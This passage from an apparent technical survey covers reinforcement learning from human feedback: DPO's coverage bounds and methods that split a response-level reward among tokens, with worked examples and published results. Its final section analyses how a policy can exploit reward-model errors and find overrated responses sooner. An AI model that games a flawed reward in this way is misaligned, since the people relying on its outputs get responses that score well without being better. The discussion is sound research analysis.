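A policy can perform well even if its token scores are hard to interpret. Jia and colleagues bound DPO's loss for environments with deterministic transitions, using their change of trajectory measure lemma. Measured by the penalised objective, the loss is at most of the order of

H^(3/2) · V · e^(2V) · √( C_sa(Π) · ln(|Π|/δ) / n )

The returns lie between 0 and V, |Π| is the number of candidate policies, n is the number of comparisons, and C_sa(Π) is the state-action concentrability of the worst-covered candidate. The data come from π_ref. This theorem needs more than single-policy coverage because DPO doesn't search for a worst case.

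The proof assumes that the best penalised policy is among the candidates and that, for every candidate and trajectory, the probability ratio π(τ)/π_ref(τ) lies between e^(−V/β) and e^(V/β). The second assumption already caps C_traj at e^(V/β). With V = 1 and β = 0.05, the value Yuan and colleagues used, this cap is about 485 million. The theorem can replace a factor of this size with a much smaller C_sa when different trajectories pass through the same states, as they can in robotics.

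In text generation, C_sa is essentially C_traj because the last state contains the whole response. In the date example, the best policy is 1.5 times as likely as the reference to write the right day, 2.5 times as likely to write the right day and month, and 4.5 times as likely to write the full date. So the largest state-action ratio is the ratio for the complete response.

The theorem's possibly exponential improvement over trajectory coverage disappears in text generation, but the penalty still provides some protection. The closed form for π* implies that the best penalised policy never makes a response of any length more than e^(V/β) times as probable as the reference does. When V and β both equal 1, that limit is about 2.7. But a strong penalty also limits how far the policy can improve on the reference.

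Structure in the model class could restore more. Suppose a response has 100 tokens, each right token adds 0.01 to the reward, and β is 0.01. The reference policy gets each token right 50 percent of the time and the best policy 73 percent. If the state is the text so far, C_sa is about 3 × 10¹⁶. If the reference policy and every candidate policy choose tokens by position alone, the position can serve as the state and C_sa is only 1.46. Real language models read the earlier text, so they don't satisfy this condition exactly.

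A less restrictive option is to assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, as Zhong and colleagues do in a theoretical version of RTO. This version fits the weights by maximum likelihood and subtracts a penalty from the reward of each token whose features the comparisons cover poorly. The loss depends on a coverage term that sums the uncertainty about every token the best policy generates. In the 100-token example, this term is about 103/√n if each position has its own weight and about 10/√n if all positions share one. The full bound multiplies the term by a factor that grows roughly as the square root of the number of weights. Because different texts provide evidence about the same weights, the comparisons can cover a response without including a nearly identical one.

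This guarantee doesn't cover the practical version of RTO, which takes its scores from a DPO model and has neither the fixed features nor the penalty. A neural network does generalize across texts, but nothing ensures that it generalizes correctly. On ProcessBench, much of what the implicit reward models had learned didn't carry over to solutions in a new format.

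## Spreading a response's reward over its tokens

DPO produces token scores without a separate reward network. Other methods keep an ordinary reward model, which scores complete responses, and divide each score among the response's tokens. PPO then trains on these shares instead of receiving the whole score at the last token. This leaves the training objective unchanged but may speed up learning.

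### Equal totals and the best policy

Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018) set out the principle behind these methods in *RUDDER*. If two reward schemes give every trajectory the same total, every policy has the same average return under both, so the same policies are best. The argument requires undiscounted rewards and episodes that end, but the rewards may depend on history.

For text, one can also show that the two schemes rank every single choice of token the same way. Let r and r̂ be two rewards that depend on the text so far, s, and the next token, a, and suppose their totals agree on every complete response. Define Φ(s) as the sum of r̂ − r over the tokens written so far. Only one sequence of tokens leads to s, so Φ(s) is a single number. Adding a token changes Φ by that token's difference in reward, which gives

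r̂(s, a) = r(s, a) + Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

where s′ is the text after adding a. Φ is 0 at the prompt because the response is still empty, and 0 at the end of every response because the totals agree. The two rewards therefore differ only by potential-based shaping, which leaves the ranking of next tokens unchanged. A penalty for moving away from the reference model doesn't affect the proof, because it is the same under both rewards.

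Some ways of dividing the reward make learning easier than others. Arjona-Medina and colleagues reward each step with the change it causes in expected return. Suppose a correct three-token date earns 8, anything else earns 0, and the current policy gets each token right half the time. The expected return is 2 after the right day, 4 after the right day and month, and 8 after the full date, so, counting from 0, the tokens earn 2, 2 and 4. A wrong month after the right day earns −2, because the expected return falls from 2 to 0.

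After the right day, the month then earns 2 or −2 equally often, so the average reward still to come is 0. As with a reward equal to the optimal advantage, the learner no longer has to look ahead. RUDDER estimates these changes as differences between an LSTM's consecutive predictions of the return, as one of Early and colleagues' models does. Arjona-Medina and colleagues report much faster learning on artificial tasks with delayed rewards, and higher scores for PPO on Atari games, especially those with long delays. *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) describes several successors, the simplest of which gives every step an equal share of the return.

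### Discounting and truncated estimates

A discount factor below 1 breaks the equivalence. With a factor of 0.99 and 100-token responses, a reward of 2 at the last token is worth 0.74 at the first, while a reward of 1 at the first token is still worth 1. A rule that rewards one response late and another early can therefore give the worse response a higher discounted return. Developers usually avoid this by setting the factor to 1 or very close to it for text.

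PPO's advantage estimates cause a similar problem. A value network V predicts the reward still to come, and the usual estimate for token t is

Â_t = δ_t + γλ · δ_{t+1} + (γλ)² · δ_{t+2} + …, where δ_t = r_t + γV(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t)

The parameter λ gives less weight to distant terms, which reduces noise. Chen and colleagues set it to 0.95 in their S2T-RLHF experiments.

If γ is 1 and the value network is exact, redistributing the reward does not change PPO's update, because the correct values shift by −Φ and the shaping terms cancel in every δ. Any effect on learning must come from errors in the value network.

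Early in training those errors are large. Suppose the network predicts 0 for every token, so that λ acts as a discount factor, and a 100-token response scores 2. If the whole score comes at the end, the first token's estimated advantage is about 0.012. If each token gets 0.02, the estimate is about 0.40, or 32 times as large. Spreading the score gives early tokens a usable signal, but λ can also reverse the ranking of two responses, just as discounting can.

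### Three rules on one review

Suppose a reward model scores the review "Dull plot. Great cast.", with each word as a token. It subtracts 2 for "Dull", adds 3 for "Great", and adds 1 more when "Great" and "cast" both appear, so the total is 2.

*Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chan, Sun and colleagues, 2024) splits the score among the tokens in proportion to attention. The method takes the weights that the reward model's last layer places on each token when it computes the score, averages them over the layer's parallel attention heads, and rescales them to add up to 1. If the weights here are 0.1, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, the words receive 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 and 1. The reward model already computes these weights, so the method adds little computation. But attention weights are never negative, so every token's share has the same sign as the total. "Dull" receives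 a positive reward even though it lowered the score.

*SCAR* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff. A word's Shapley value is the average change in the score when that word is added, taken over every possible order of adding the words. "Great" adds 3 if it comes before "cast" and 4 if it comes after, so its value is 3.5. "Cast" adds 0 or 1, so its value is 0.5. The values of "Dull" and "plot" are −2 and 0.

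An exact calculation needs a score for every subset of tokens, which is over a million scores for a 20-token response. Cao and colleagues use an approximation whose computation grows with the square of the number of units, which are tokens or, in long responses, phrases or sentences. They replace missing words with blank spaces, so the method relies on the reward model giving sensible scores to text with gaps. One of their examples is a film review that starts negative and ends positive. Their method gives "moving" 4.0 and "sit", from the phrase "disturbing to sit through", −1.8, while the attention rule gives much of the credit to the final full stop.

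S2T-RLHF divides the score among sentences first. For each sentence, Chen and colleagues delete single words and record how the score and the sentence's embedding (a vector that represents its meaning) change. From these changes they estimate an influence vector, the direction in which the sentence's meaning affects the score. A bargaining formula then turns the influence vectors into shares. With two sentences, the formula makes each share proportional to the length of the sentence's vector. If the lengths are 1 and 3, the sentences earn 0.5 and 1.5. A small network then splits each sentence's share among its tokens. Suppose it gives 80 percent to the first word of each sentence:

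| Word | Attention | Shapley | Sentence, then token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dull | 0.2 | −2.0 | 0.4 |
| plot | 0.2 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Great | 0.6 | 3.5 | 1.2 |
| cast | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Total | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

The bargaining shares are always positive, so this rule can't penalise "Dull" either. In practice, Chen and colleagues compute one advantage for the whole response and multiply it by a factor for each token, rather than using these amounts as rewards. They clip the factors to prevent extreme values. The equal-totals proof doesn't cover this version.

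The proof for single tokens doesn't fully cover attention or Shapley rewards either, because in both, a token's reward depends on later words. Suppose the model could write "film" instead of "cast", and "film" adds 0.7 on its own. The review ending in "cast" has the higher total, 2 against 1.7. But the Shapley rule assigns half of the bonus for "Great cast" to "Great", so "cast" earns 0.5 and "film" earns 0.7. PPO credits a token only with rewards from that token onwards, so at the last word it favours "film".

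Cao and colleagues leave 20 percent of the score at the last token in two of their three tasks. In the example, that gives "cast" 0.8 and "film" 0.9, so the wrong word still gets more reward. In their proof, Cao and colleagues compare only the totals of complete responses, while Chan and colleagues assume in theirs that the text so far already determines the rest of the response. Arjona-Medina and colleagues prefer differences between consecutive predictions partly because credit based on later steps can make rewards non-Markovian and noisy.

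### Learning speed and final reward

Chan and colleagues tested attention shares on three tasks. GPT-2 wrote film reviews, with a sentiment classifier as the reward model. GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, summarised Reddit posts, and a 7-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA model answered requests. All methods used the same PPO settings. The table gives the average reward during training:

| Task | Whole score at the end | Equal shares | Attention shares |
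|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | 7.21 | 6.60 | 8.32 |
| Summaries | 9.03 | 9.03 | 9.18 |
| Dialogue | 5.78 | 6.44 | 6.55 |

On film reviews, training with attention shares reached standard PPO's best reward in fewer than half as many steps. The gain on summaries is within the margin of error. On dialogue, equal shares account for most of the improvement, although they contain no information about which tokens mattered.

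Cao and colleagues used similar tasks, with a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model for the summaries, and averaged five runs. These are the rewards on test prompts after training:

| Task | Whole score at the end | Equal shares | Shapley shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | 6.86 | 7.73 | 9.27 |
| Summaries | 1.60 | 1.68 | 4.35 |
| Dialogue | 6.93 | 6.17 | 7.31 |

Models trained with Shapley shares also learned faster than those trained with standard PPO, and they beat those trained with attention shares on all three tasks. Equal shares hurt performance on film reviews and helped on dialogue in Chan and colleagues' experiments, but had the opposite effects in these experiments. Although the two teams measured reward at different points, the reversal suggests that the effect of dense rewards depends heavily on the training setup.

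### Other judges

All those figures come from the reward model used to train the policy, so they measure how well PPO optimised that model's score, not whether the responses improved. Language-model judges gave some independent support. On AlpacaEval 2, they preferred responses from the dialogue policy trained with attention shares to those from standard PPO 69 percent of the time. Chan and colleagues don't report this comparison for equal shares.

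With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, summaries from training with Shapley shares beat those from standard PPO 61 percent of the time and those from attention shares 60 percent of the time. On dialogue, judged by GPT-4 Turbo, the win rates were 56 and 55 percent, respectively.

Chen and colleagues trained Gemma-2-9B on dialogue with a 2-billion-parameter reward model and had GPT-4o-mini judge the responses. S2T-RLHF beat standard PPO by about 53 percent to 37, attention shares by 52 to 38, and Shapley shares by 48 to 43, and the rest were ties. They also had a larger reward model judge responses to five sets of prompts, four of them absent from training. S2T-RLHF won more often than it lost against standard PPO on all five, against Shapley shares on four and against attention shares on three, sometimes by less than a point. The bargaining step contributed little, since giving every sentence an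 equal share instead lowered the win rate against standard PPO only from 53.3 to 51.4 percent.

The S2T-RLHF paper argues that the main benefit of sentence-level credit is stability. In one run with a high learning rate, training reward fell below zero for long periods when credit was divided using attention or Shapley values, but not with S2T-RLHF. The measurements over three runs are less clear. Early in training, PPO's objective changed by an average of 0.001 between checkpoints with S2T-RLHF and 0.011 with standard PPO, but the reported variation in each figure is larger than the gap between them. Reward scores within a batch also varied more with S2T-RLHF.

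### Equal computing time

Fewer training steps save little if each step takes much longer. These are the times that Chen and colleagues measured per step on one graphics processor:

| Method | Seconds per step | Extra time |
|---|---|---|
| Standard PPO | 11.7 | |
| Attention shares | 13.2 | 14% |
| S2T-RLHF | 21.2 | 82% |
| Shapley shares | 27.0 | 131% |

They compared the methods' win rates at the same optimisation budget, not the same running time. Standard PPO could take about 80 percent more steps in the time S2T-RLHF needs, and they didn't test whether the extra steps would close the gap.

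Cao and colleagues plotted reward against computing time for summaries. Shapley values for single tokens took 48 hours per 1,000 steps and reached a lower reward than attention shares in the same computing time. Shapley values for phrases took 7 hours and reached a higher reward than the other methods. This is the most direct evidence that redistribution can be worth its extra computing time, but it comes from one run per method and relies on the training reward.

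*MA-RLHF* (Chai, Sun and colleagues, 2024) gets a similar benefit by shortening the sequence of decisions. It groups consecutive tokens into larger actions, usually of a fixed length, and PPO estimates one advantage per group. With groups of five, a 100-token response has 20 decisions. If λ is 0.95 and the value network predicts 0, 38 percent of the final reward reaches the first group, compared with 0.6 percent reaching the first token without grouping.

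In tests with Gemma models, this method matched standard PPO's reward in 50 to 60 percent of the training time, with no extra computation per step. GPT-4 and human raters also preferred its responses, though Chai and colleagues used only 50 examples per task. The human ratings are still valuable because the other three teams relied on automated judges.

### Errors that redistribution preserves

A redistribution rule uses only the reward model, the prompt and the response, so it can show which words affected the reward model's score but adds no information about what people prefer. Suppose the reward model gives "Dull plot. Great cast." a score of 2, but people would give it 0. Every column in the table of shares still adds up to 2, so a policy that maximises the total will produce the review just as readily as it would without redistribution. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method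 can't correct such errors.

More efficient training may even make the errors matter more, because the policy finds overrated responses sooner. Chan and colleagues mention this risk and say they saw no sign of it but didn't investigate it fully. Their summarization results give some reason for concern. Summaries from the policy trained with Shapley shares had an average reward 2.75 higher than those from standard PPO. If every pair of summaries had that gap, a Bradley–Terry judge who agreed with the reward model would prefer the Shapley summaries 94 percent of the time, but Gemini preferred them only 61 percent of the time. On dialogue, the gap was 0.38, which predicts 59 percent, close to the observed 56. These results fit a pattern in which small gains in reward carry over to other judges but large ones mostly don't. The comparison is only suggestive, though, because gaps that vary between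 pairs would lower the predicted rates, and Gemini may not judge as people do.

Redistribution can help because real training runs stop long before they find the best policy, and some fail altogether. When Chan and colleagues required film reviews of 140 to 160 tokens, standard PPO often lost a good policy it had already found, while every method with token rewards stayed stable. Distributing the reward by attention also achieved higher rewards than standard PPO at almost every distance from the reference model, so the gain didn't come simply from moving further away. If the reward model is accurate for responses near the reference model, a developer can use these methods to reach a good policy sooner and then stop.

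That is a real benefit, but it doesn't require correct credit for each token. Giving every token an equal share was just as stable on the long reviews, and Chan and colleagues note that other settings might have prevented standard PPO's failures. Setting λ to 1 is an obvious candidate, since it stops the final reward from fading before it reaches the early tokens. Neither they nor Cao and colleagues report trying it.
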